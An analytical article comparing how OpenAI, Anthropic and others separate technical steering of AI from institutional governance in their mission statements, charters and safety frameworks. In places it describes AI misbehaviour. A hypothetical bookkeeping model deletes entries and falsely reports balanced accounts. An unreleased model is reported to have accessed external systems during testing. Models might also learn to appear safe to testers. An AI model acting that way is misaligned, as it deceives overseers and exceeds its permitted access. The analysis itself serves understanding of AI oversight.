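# Technical steering and institutional governance in the mission statements of AI alignment organisations

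## Steering a system and governing its use

AI alignment is a field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Companies that build large AI models, independent research institutes and some public bodies work on it, and most publish a mission statement, a research agenda or a description of what a team does. Two tasks recur in these documents. Technical steering means shaping and checking how an AI system behaves, through training, testing, monitoring or design. Institutional governance means the rules, bodies and procedures that determine who may build, release and use a system, and for what. The word "alignment" often covers both, which makes it hard to tell which one an organisation is promising to do.

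Allan Dafoe already drew this division in the research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), where AI safety covers the technical questions of how people build AI, and AI governance covers the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. In a later handbook chapter, also titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) included norms and institutions from every part of society, so governance covers a company's release committee as well as a statute.

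### What a developer controls

To make a model, developers gather and clean text, images and other material, then run pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Post-training then adjusts the model. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and other parts. After releasing the product, developers monitor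 how people use it and update it.

At each stage some steps act on the system, and others settle what people may do with it.

| Stage | Steering | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing hazardous material from the data; rewarding preferred answers | Deciding whether to train the model at all; approving the rules for its behaviour |
| Testing | Measuring dangerous abilities; attacking the model to find its weaknesses | Setting the result that blocks a release; choosing who runs the tests |
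| Release | Adding filters for harmful requests and answers | Deciding whether to release, in what stages, and whether outsiders may download the model |
| Access | Building the software that limits what each account can do | Vetting customers; closing the accounts of those who break the rules |
| Use | Monitoring the system's behaviour; correcting faults | Writing and enforcing a use policy; reporting incidents |

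Steering and governance are closely linked in testing. Measuring whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is part of steering, because it checks the system. Deciding how much help is too much, and who may overrule that judgement, is governance, and measurement cannot settle either question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating the risks that developers decide to accept before a release.

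Some work involves both steering and governance. Many developers write a behaviour specification, a document that defines how a model should act in various situations. Choosing its contents is governance, and training a model to follow it is steering. Work that involves the law is not always governance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) distinguishes legal regulation, which places requirements on the people and firms that produce and use AI, from legal alignment, which means designing the systems themselves to follow legal rules and principles. Engineers who train a model to refuse an illegal order are steering it, even though the law determines which orders are illegal.

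### How the tasks come apart

An interior ministry could buy an AI model and, without the warrant the law requires, have it combine phone records, camera footage and membership lists to report who attends opposition meetings. The model could do this without making mistakes or going beyond its instructions. It would have what researchers call intent alignment, since it tries to do what its principal (the person or body whose intentions it should follow) wants. It would do well on every measure of steering, and better steering would make the surveillance more effective. The failure would lie in the decisions about who got the model, for what purpose, and who would check its use.

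The seller might have kept to its own safety rules throughout. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which state the risks they measure and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that unlawful surveillance gets less emphasis. A better-trained model might have refused the ministry, but someone would first have had to decide that it should refuse a government customer, and the model would have needed a way to find out whether a warrant existed.

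Suppose a company has an independent board, outside auditors, a release committee that can veto any product and a protected channel for staff who want to report a danger. It sells a bookkeeping model that has passed all its tests. After release, the model starts deleting entries it cannot reconcile, then reports that the accounts balance. The committee withdraws it within two days and tells every customer. Nobody breaks a rule, and the company's procedures limit the damage. The fault is in steering, and those procedures cannot make the model keep honest books.

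Something like the second case has happened, though the parallel is loose. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal testing of its hacking abilities. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause was an act of governance, and a fault in a model's behaviour was part of the background. But OpenAI was also rewriting safety rules that it considered out of date, so its supervision was imperfect too.

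In *Aligned with Whom*, written for a handbook of AI governance, Korinek and Balwit (2022) give a similar pair of examples. Ted wants his hiring tool to be fair, so he leaves race out of its data, but the tool infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. Mark's recommendation system increases engagement on a social network, as he asked, and he leaves it running after he learns that it polarises users. Korinek and Balwit call Ted's case a failure of direct alignment, meaning alignment with the operator's goals, and Mark's a failure of social alignment, meaning alignment with the interests of everyone affected.

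In all four stories a reader can identify someone who might have prevented the harm, but that is not always possible. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, Dafoe distinguished structural risks from misuse and accidents. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl and climate change without any one person's malice or negligence, and AI could do harm in the same way. If so, governance has to cover more than bad customers and careless engineers, and it may be hard to say who is responsible for a failure.

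### What counts as conflation

Conflation, in the strict sense, means treating a claim about one task, or success at it, as if it applied to the other. The ministry's supplier would make this mistake if it declared the model safe for public service because the model follows instructions in nearly every test. The bookkeeping company would make the reverse mistake if it cited its independent board as proof that its model is reliable. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) attributes the first mistake to a whole tradition of technical work that, according to the paper, assumes a system is safe if it does what its operator tells it. Few researchers would endorse that assumption if it were stated so plainly, but a mission statement can still depend on it without anyone having noticed.

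A document can cover both steering a system and governing its use without conflating them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is a fair example. One part describes how the company tests models and sorts their abilities into tiers of risk. Another says that if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures bring the risk down. A separate chapter makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with California's law on frontier AI and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and the ministry's surveillance would not fit comfortably into any of them. This is an important gap, but the framework lists its categories openly and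 does not present test results as answers about surveillance.

An organisation can also have a broad mission without confusing steering with governance. In Dafoe's agenda, safety and governance share the goal of helping humanity develop beneficial AI, and an organisation may reasonably adopt that whole goal as its mission. In *AI Governance*, an entry in the user-written wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, Gyrodiot calls technical alignment a necessary step towards AI that benefits society but "by no means sufficient". Someone who holds that view has good reason to write a mission that covers both tasks, and can do so without claiming that one replaces the other.

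In a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a small research organisation, Peli Grietzer objected that talk of a single "alignment problem" runs together at least six different problems. They include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making systems good at the tasks people set them, and making sure that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long run. People who use the one term tend to assume, without argument, that solving their favourite problem will solve the rest. The institute itself has the broad purpose of directing the impact of AI towards human autonomy and flourishing, but the essay names two complementary fronts, technical safety engineering and the reform of the institutions that develop, deploy and govern AI. It argues that neither is enough alone, because controllable systems in badly run institutions may amplify existing injustices, while attention only to present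 harms can lead people to overlook technical dangers.

### Four questions for a sentence

To find a substitution in any sentence of a document, it helps to ask what is under control, who controls it, what would show success, and who is accountable for failure.

An invented mission statement might read, "We build aligned AI, so that the most powerful technology of our time serves everyone." The first half concerns a model's behaviour, which the company's engineers control, and tests could show success. The second half concerns who gets to use the technology and who gains or loses by it. Customers, governments and the company's own sales staff control that, and only evidence from outside the laboratory could show success. The sentence fails the test because "so that" applies the first half's answers to the second, as if making a model behave well also settled who benefits from it. Neither half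 identifies who is responsible for failure, which is a weakness but would not by itself be conflation.

A rewrite might read: "Our engineers train and test models to do what their users ask, publish how often the models fail, and answer to our board for those failures. A separate access committee decides who may use the models and for what, publishes every confirmed case of misuse, and answers to the regulator for its decisions." This version is longer and duller, but it passes because each task has its own object, people in charge, evidence and line of responsibility. The company could still ignore what it wrote, or the committee could do its job badly.

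A mission statement of a dozen words will rarely answer all four questions and shouldn't be expected to. "We want AI to benefit everyone", for example, answers none of them. Other documents from the same organisation may answer them, but until they do, the statement is vague. A statement conflates the two tasks only when it answers a question about one with an answer about the other.

### The documents and whom they bind

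A research agenda lists the problems an organisation plans to work on and the methods it will use. Researchers read it to find problems to work on, and funders read it to decide what to fund. Dafoe wrote his agenda for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme risks, and warned in the preface that it would not give firm advice on what to do first. Such an agenda is not binding, and its authors can revise it whenever the field changes.

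Team charters state the task, resources and powers of a group inside an organisation. Staff and job applicants read them, as do journalists when a team is in dispute with its managers. Outsiders can learn more from a charter than from a mission statement, because a charter may mention people and computing power. However, the managers who granted those resources can usually withdraw them.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents in 2023, but the law now covers some of them. California sets transparency requirements for them, and the European Union's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable models, with a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited in early 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits.

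The mission statement is the most widely read of these documents and has the most unusual legal status. EBSCO's *Mission and vision statements* describes it as a short declaration of purpose for people inside and outside the organisation. *The real mission of the mission statement* (Alegre, Berbegal-Mirabent and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 53 articles and concluded that organisations use mission statements widely but that the theory behind them is poor. The review sorted the research into four themes, none of which was accountability to outsiders: how organisations develop a mission, what goes into it, how it affects employees, and how it affects performance.

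In the United States, a nonprofit also reports its mission to the IRS every year on Form 990. The IRS asks for the mission as adopted by the governing body, not the standard charitable language of the founding documents. According to the newsletter Nonprofit Issues, an officer signs the form under penalty of perjury. By signing, the officer attests that the form is accurate but does not promise that the nonprofit will carry out its mission.

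An organisation's founding papers carry more legal weight than its mission statement, and they can stay the same while the mission changes. NCFP's *How Purpose and Mission Interplay* (2002), a guide for family foundations, describes a donor who keeps his foundation's broad legal purposes, adopts a new mission statement about diabetes and arthritis, and then leaves the foundation his money on condition that it serve that mission. The mission has force in that case because his will refers to it. Companies can also write a purpose into their founding papers. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form that some AI developers have chosen, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. But under the Delaware Code, these provisions give directors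 no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit.

In 2026, a federal court in California heard a case about whether a founding mission can bind an AI developer without such a document. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the court had to consider whether their communications with Musk around the company's formation had created a charitable trust, and whether they had violated it through a restructuring that ended the nonprofit board's sole control of the for-profit arm. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the claim that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission, so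 the verdict left open whether that mission had ever bound them.

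## OpenAI's mission documents from 2016 to 2026

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later added a for-profit arm, which sells ChatGPT. The nonprofit's yearly Form 990 filings show how the wording of its mission changed over time, and can be compared with the company's charter and its many statements about safety. These documents give quite different answers to the four questions of what is under control, who controls it, what would show success, and who is accountable for failure.

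### The tax filings

On the form for 2016, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. It wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and it promised to share its plans and capabilities openly. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) collected the wording of every form from 2016 to 2024 and compared the changes.

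Building safe technology is technical steering. The aim concerning who benefits is closer to governance, because it depends on who can use the technology and on what terms. OpenAI joined the two aims with "and", which keeps them separate. It did not specify who controls either one, what would count as success or who answers for failure. The statement is therefore vague, but it does not conflate the two aims. It is also rather modest, since OpenAI promised only to help.

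OpenAI removed the promise of openness from the form for 2018. It made a larger change in the form for 2021, dropping "help the world" and stating its own goal to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". This wording handles technical steering and institutional governance better than any other in the series because it commits OpenAI both to making the technology safe and to deploying it responsibly.

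The same rewrite made the next part less clear, though. Spreading the benefits widely had been a separate aim, but now it followed the word "ensuring", as though it would result from the responsible deployment of safe AI. This resembles the "so that" in the invented mission statement about aligned AI that serves everyone. It is a milder case because decisions about deployment do partly determine who benefits, along with prices, governments and customers.

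The word "safely" first appeared in the mission on OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022, which said that OpenAI meant to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". The adverb modifies "benefits", and it could refer to a model that behaves reliably, a cautious release, or a society that gets through the change without much damage. The wording stayed the same on the form for 2023, which the chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in November 2024. A year later he signed the form for 2024, which shortened the mission to a single sentence saying that OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

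News coverage noted the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing had contained the word. However, among the versions quoted in the article, only those from the 2022 and 2023 forms contain "safely"; all the earlier ones have "safe". The article also quotes six versions, which makes five changes rather than the six in its title. Alnoor Ebrahim, the professor who first noticed the edit, read it as a sign that profit now came before safety.

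OpenAI's 2024 mission statement mentions neither technical steering nor institutional governance. It dropped both the word "safely" and the phrase "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". Losing the phrase probably mattered more, because it described what OpenAI would do about each task, while "safely" had been ambiguous since it was added.

Governance and technical steering both appear further down the same form, in the section on the year's accomplishments. There OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity", and described the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee it had formed in May 2024 to oversee safety and security measures in developing and deploying models. After 90 days the committee made recommendations on matters such as independent governance and transparency, and OpenAI adopted them. A separate item covers deliberative alignment, a training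 method that teaches models the text of written safety rules, and neither item serves as evidence for the other.

### The Charter

The one-sentence mission had been in OpenAI's Charter since 2018, before it appeared on the tax form. The Charter also defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its version of the mission never contained the word "safely". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes the passage on the nonprofit's purpose from its founding legal document, the Articles of Incorporation. That passage doesn't contain the word either.

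For several years, OpenAI gave the public one mission statement and the tax authorities a longer one. It may have removed the safety language from the longer version to make the two match, rather than because it had decided to abandon safety. That would explain the exact wording, which a wish to play down safety would not. The motive is still uncertain, because OpenAI could also have made the texts match by adding the safety language to the Charter. Its own explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". On that account, safety is a means to the mission and does not need to appear in it.

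The mission sentence does badly on the four questions. It uses "ensure", a strong verb, for an outcome that covers everyone on Earth and that no single company can control. It includes no measure of success and doesn't identify who is responsible for failure. OpenAI softened the commitment in the Charter by adding that it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the outcome.

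The rest of the Charter is more informative. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The phrase "any influence we obtain" allows that OpenAI might not have much. This commitment concerns governance, and a ministry that used an obedient model for unlawful surveillance would be a failure under it. Under "Long-term safety", the company commits to doing "the research required to make AGI safe" and to encouraging other developers to adopt it. This is steering, where an example of failure would be a bookkeeping model that deleted entries and reported balanced accounts.

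Under "Long-term safety" in its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI worried that a race in the last stages of AGI development would leave too little time for precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is a governance rule because it concerns who builds the technology, but its purpose is to allow time for technical steering. It is the easiest commitment in the Charter to check because it pairs a condition with an action. However, OpenAI and the other project would agree case by case on whether the condition applied, and no outside body was given a part in that decision.

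OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being an obligation to put someone else's interests first. The statement identifies who benefits from the duty, but not who could complain on humanity's behalf if OpenAI breached it.

### Society's bounds as part of alignment

In 2023, OpenAI first raised governance while discussing technical alignment, a habit that returns in its later documents. Its statement on preparing for AGI described three near-term jobs: releasing systems gradually, making models more "aligned and steerable", and starting a global conversation about how to govern them and share their benefits. Although governance was a separate item on this list, OpenAI wrote straight after the sentence on aligned models that society should "agree on extremely wide bounds of how AI can be used", with users free to choose within them.

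The statement distinguished technical steering from institutional governance. OpenAI wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. It added that slowing down might be worthwhile to let society adapt, even if the technical alignment problem did not require it. In the same year the company announced a Superalignment team for the technical problem. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever also published a separate proposal on governance. The Decoder reported that they wanted people to decide the limits and goals of such systems democratically.

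OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, divides the risks of AI into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Human misuse is people applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, for example through surveillance. Misaligned AI is AI whose behaviour departs from "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Societal disruption covers effects such as inequality, social tension and shifts in a society's values, which can occur even when no one misuses AI and no system is misaligned.

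The definition of misalignment is loose because its four standards can conflict. The ministry's model follows its instructions and its operator's intent but violates the values of the people it monitors. Whether that counts as misuse, misalignment or both depends on whose values are "relevant", which OpenAI did not specify.

Further on, OpenAI lists five principles, one of which is human control. Under this principle it explains its "approach to alignment" and gives democracy a role. Decisions about how AI behaves and what it may do should fall within "broad bounds set by society". OpenAI says it invites the public to help form its policies, citing a grant programme for experiments in democratic input and the publication of the Model Spec, its behaviour specification, with a request for comments. It also works on training models to reason about such written policies so that they follow them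 reliably.

OpenAI arguably conflates technical steering with institutional governance by listing a procedure for deciding who sets the rules among alignment techniques, next to methods for supervising models and shutting them down. A reader could conclude that a model which obeys the Model Spec has thereby satisfied society. OpenAI's summary of the principle, that it works to develop AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals", adds to the confusion because it makes a quality of institutions sound like a feature of a product.

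On a closer reading, the passage describes two steps, in which people first decide what the rules should be and engineers then train the model to follow them. The order matters because engineers can't judge whether the model behaves as intended until somebody has decided what is intended. OpenAI's view that society should have a large part in this decision is a claim about where a model's rules ought to come from. One can reject the claim, for instance by holding that a company which bears the legal risk should write the rules for its own product. Even so, the passage doesn't equate training a model to follow rules with choosing those rules democratically.

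Suppose OpenAI had written the Model Spec in secret, with no outside comment, and its models then followed it perfectly. By the standards of the 2025 statement, the training would have worked and the rule-making would have failed. A text that conflated the two tasks would have no way to separate those verdicts. So the passage seems to me<br>

a reasoned claim in an awkward place, and falls short of conflation.

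Its weakness is in governance. "Set by society" is a demanding standard, but a grant programme and a call for comments are only consultation, and OpenAI still decides what to keep. Citing that consultation as proof that society had set the bounds would substitute weak governance for strong governance. The three categories of failure also do not obviously cover a developer that writes bad rules on its own authority.

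The 2025 statement leaves it unclear who is accountable. In it, OpenAI calls safety a shared responsibility that no single organisation can meet. For hard trade-offs, OpenAI refers to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which assigns responsibility for dangerous capabilities more clearly. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The 2025 statement does not make anyone in particular responsible for ensuring that the public has a say.

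### From principles to policy in 2026

In April 2026, Altman set out five principles in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Alignment comes up under resilience rather than as its own principle, after a passage on how society might defend itself against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. Altman adds that such defences are not OpenAI's "only safety strategy", and that the company must also make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment". In 2025, society's input had been part of the approach to alignment. *Our principles* has a clearer arrangement, with technical alignment as one strategy alongside society-wide defences.

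Under democratization, Altman wants everyone to have access to AI and, "in addition", wants democratic processes to settle key decisions, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". This second aim matters because a company that sells subscriptions could easily treat wide access as shared power. Altman leans towards this in the opening of the post, where he contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, and gives OpenAI's goal as putting general AI into as many hands as possible. But a ChatGPT account doesn't give its holder a vote on what OpenAI releases. On accountability, Altman accepts that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and promises to be open about changes to the principles, but he doesn't propose who should do the scrutinising.

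In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the same five principles guide both how it builds AI and how it engages in public policy. Five days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan called *Built for broad benefit* (2026). It repeated the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity and continued: "That means building systems that help people do more of what they choose". This sentence comes closer than any other in these documents to conflation in the strict sense, because it equates an outcome for humanity with a property of systems, and a system that helped the ministry's analysts do more of what they choose would also have that property.

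The plan as a whole is better than that sentence, because it doesn't leave the reader thinking that well-behaved systems are enough. Altman and Pachocki call alignment a hard research problem in its own right, and argue that faster technical progress makes public coordination "more important, not less". They want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

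By September the company's language had become more urgent. Pachocki published an essay arguing, according to the summary in AInauten's *An Alien Mind*, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. He wanted commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce. In another post that week, quoted in Fortune (2026), OpenAI assured readers that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". This rules out machines making the decision but leaves open which people should make it, the more important question for governance.

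In his policy essay of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would continue with technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, but that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough". He added that developers also needed shared standards, including standards for when to slow or stop. Later in the essay he wrote, "Laws alone will not make advanced AI safe." He thus rejected both technical work as a substitute for governance and law as a substitute for technical work, more plainly than any of the earlier documents did.

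The essay also has specific answers to most of the four questions. For steering, Lehane describes monitoring everything a model does during a task, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that OpenAI's Astra model had to undergo before wider use inside the company. For governance, he asks Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He supports four California bills that the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would require auditors of AI to register and meet standards of independence. The other two concern children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

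If a model in development breached another organisation's protected systems, the developer would have to notify those affected promptly in writing. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" at present and wants democratically accountable standards to replace them. The essay is non-binding advocacy, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in which rules pass. But the essay is specific enough that an outsider could later compare OpenAI's lobbying with it.

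Two later documents divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, breaks the mission into goals, the first of which includes working on the alignment problem with an automated AI researcher. It then discusses international standards and common protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. A separate heading covers incident response and disclosure.

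On 30 November Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It opens with the belief that AI should give people as much power as possible and "ensure that people remain in control of the future". Taken literally, this makes the AI systems responsible for keeping people in charge, but the proposal that follows leaves that to people by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to humans. The document adds that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A system could try to do what its principal wants and still act in ways that nobody can check. OpenAI had not stated the limits of steering so strongly before.

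The governance half is less detailed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers must show adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

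### How the documents compare

| Document | Key words | Task | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form for 2016, in Willison | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Steering, with shared benefits as a separate aim | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | "the research required to make AGI safe"; "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" | Both, under separate headings | OpenAI, to humanity |
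| OpenAI, tax form for 2023 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Both, in one phrase | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, tax form for 2024 | "benefits all of humanity" | Neither | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, safety and alignment statement, 2025 | "broad bounds set by society" | Governance, placed under alignment | Shared among many organisations |
| Altman, April 2026 | "not just made by AI labs" | Both, kept apart | OpenAI, to unspecified critics |
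| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | "building systems that help people do more of what they choose" | Steering, standing in for the mission | Nobody named |
| Lehane, September 2026 | "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" | Both, kept apart | Developers, to auditors and regulators |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | "ensure that people remain in control of the future" | Both, with the line blurred at the start | No checker or sanction |

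Later documents separate technical steering from institutional governance more often than they blur the two, but genre explains part of the difference from earlier documents. A mission line on a tax form has room for only a sentence or two, while an essay by a head of global affairs is meant to argue for policy, so its author was likely to find technical work insufficient. Comparing documents of the same kind is fairer.

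The wording on the tax forms has become less informative, because the 2021 to 2023 text covered both technical steering and institutional governance and the 2024 text covers neither. The change in the statements of principle is mixed. The Charter gave research on safe AGI its own heading and conditionally promised to help a rival. *Our principles* has part of a sentence on technical alignment, and it replaces the promise with Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further. However, the 2026 list begins with democratic decisions about AI, which the Charter did not mention.

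OpenAI's broader safety statements changed most clearly, mainly by becoming firmer. In 2023 OpenAI hoped that the world's institutions would agree on bounds for AI, and it already favoured independent audits before releases and public standards for stopping a training run. By September 2026 it wanted laws on testing and assessment and supported particular bills. Accountability has changed least in practice. Pachocki and Lehane both want outside bodies to enforce safety rules on developers, but legislators would first have to create much of that system.

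## Mission documents of other developers, research institutes and public bodies

Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, sell the systems that their safety documents describe. Research institutes usually have no large model of their own and no power to stop anyone else's. A government institute may be able to test a model but not block its release. These differences limit what each organisation can honestly promise in answer to the four questions about control, success and accountability.

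### Anthropic's purpose and its two risks

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its certificate of incorporation must name a public benefit. Willison (2026) examined copies of the certificate and found that in the first one Anthropic promised advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later rewrote the ending. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

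In Anthropic's statement of purpose, the word "responsible" covers both technical steering and governance. Training Claude to be honest is responsible development, and so is refusing to sell it to an interior ministry that wants to spy on opposition meetings. Anthropic doesn't separate the two or specify what would count as success. The statement is vague, much as OpenAI's tax form for 2016 was, but it doesn't conflate steering with governance, because a company can develop something for humanity's benefit without claiming that good engineering guarantees the benefit.

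Elsewhere in its filings, Anthropic wrote that it strives "to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, and "help" is more modest than the "ensure" in OpenAI's mission. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit.

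Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy, distinguished the two tasks more clearly. It gave two reasons to worry about advanced AI. The first, which Anthropic called the technical alignment problem, is that people may struggle to build reliable, steerable systems once those systems are as intelligent as their designers. The essay compared this to a chess novice being unable to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. The second is that rapid progress would disrupt employment, the economy and the balance of power within and between nations. Anthropic expected each risk to make the other worse, since a society in turmoil would find it harder to build AI carefully.

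The essay then describes what Anthropic would do in three scenarios, depending on how hard safety turns out to be. If safety is easy, existing training methods would be largely sufficient, and the main remaining dangers would include misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers. If safety is hard but achievable, the company's main job would be to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. If it is essentially impossible, Anthropic would gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

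Steering is therefore the main task only in the middle scenario, because engineers have mostly finished it in the easy scenario and can't finish it in the hard one. In both of those cases, the most important decisions belong to institutions. This unusually clear account of how the two tasks depend on each other means that Anthropic could not treat success at steering as sufficient.

Anthropic's research list was less balanced, with five of its six headings on how models learn and behave and one on effects on society. That is reasonable for a laboratory whose staff know how to train models. Anthropic hoped that "policymakers and researchers" would use its social research to help spread the benefits of AI evenly. By naming these groups, it avoided the shortcut in OpenAI's tax form for 2021, where wide benefits seemed to follow from safe deployment.

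Anthropic also acknowledged that success at steering might be hard to recognise. A model that passes even very difficult tests could be safe, or it could have learned to appear safe to its testers. The company hoped to tell these cases apart through mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a model's internal computations in terms people can understand. It called this approach a "big, risky bet".

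The essay is weaker on who would hold the company to its strategy. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes on the essay, objected that it does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face pressure to speed up, or how other laboratories would respond, or how Anthropic would deal with governments. His objection is slightly overstated, because Anthropic did warn that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that its own safety research might hasten dangerous technology. But it called managing these risks a balancing act and left itself to judge the balance. Its main answer on accountability was a plan to make commitments that outsiders could check.

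### Anthropic's scaling policy

Those commitments appeared in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The first version set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The rule made the decision to continue building a system depend on a measurement of that system, and it applied regardless of what other companies did.

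Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, calling it a voluntary framework in the announcement (Anthropic, 2026), and has revised it several times since. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns of a table. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what competitors do, but it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

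Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are good enough.

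This separates steering from governance more explicitly than anything in OpenAI's Charter. Anthropic accepts that making Claude safe would not make AI as a whole safe, and it identifies the missing institution. But while reaching this clearer position, it gave up its old policy's firmer commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. The new policy allows it to continue partly because rivals would do so anyway. A sound argument about the limits of one company's power can also serve as an excuse, and it is difficult to tell from the policy alone whether this one will.

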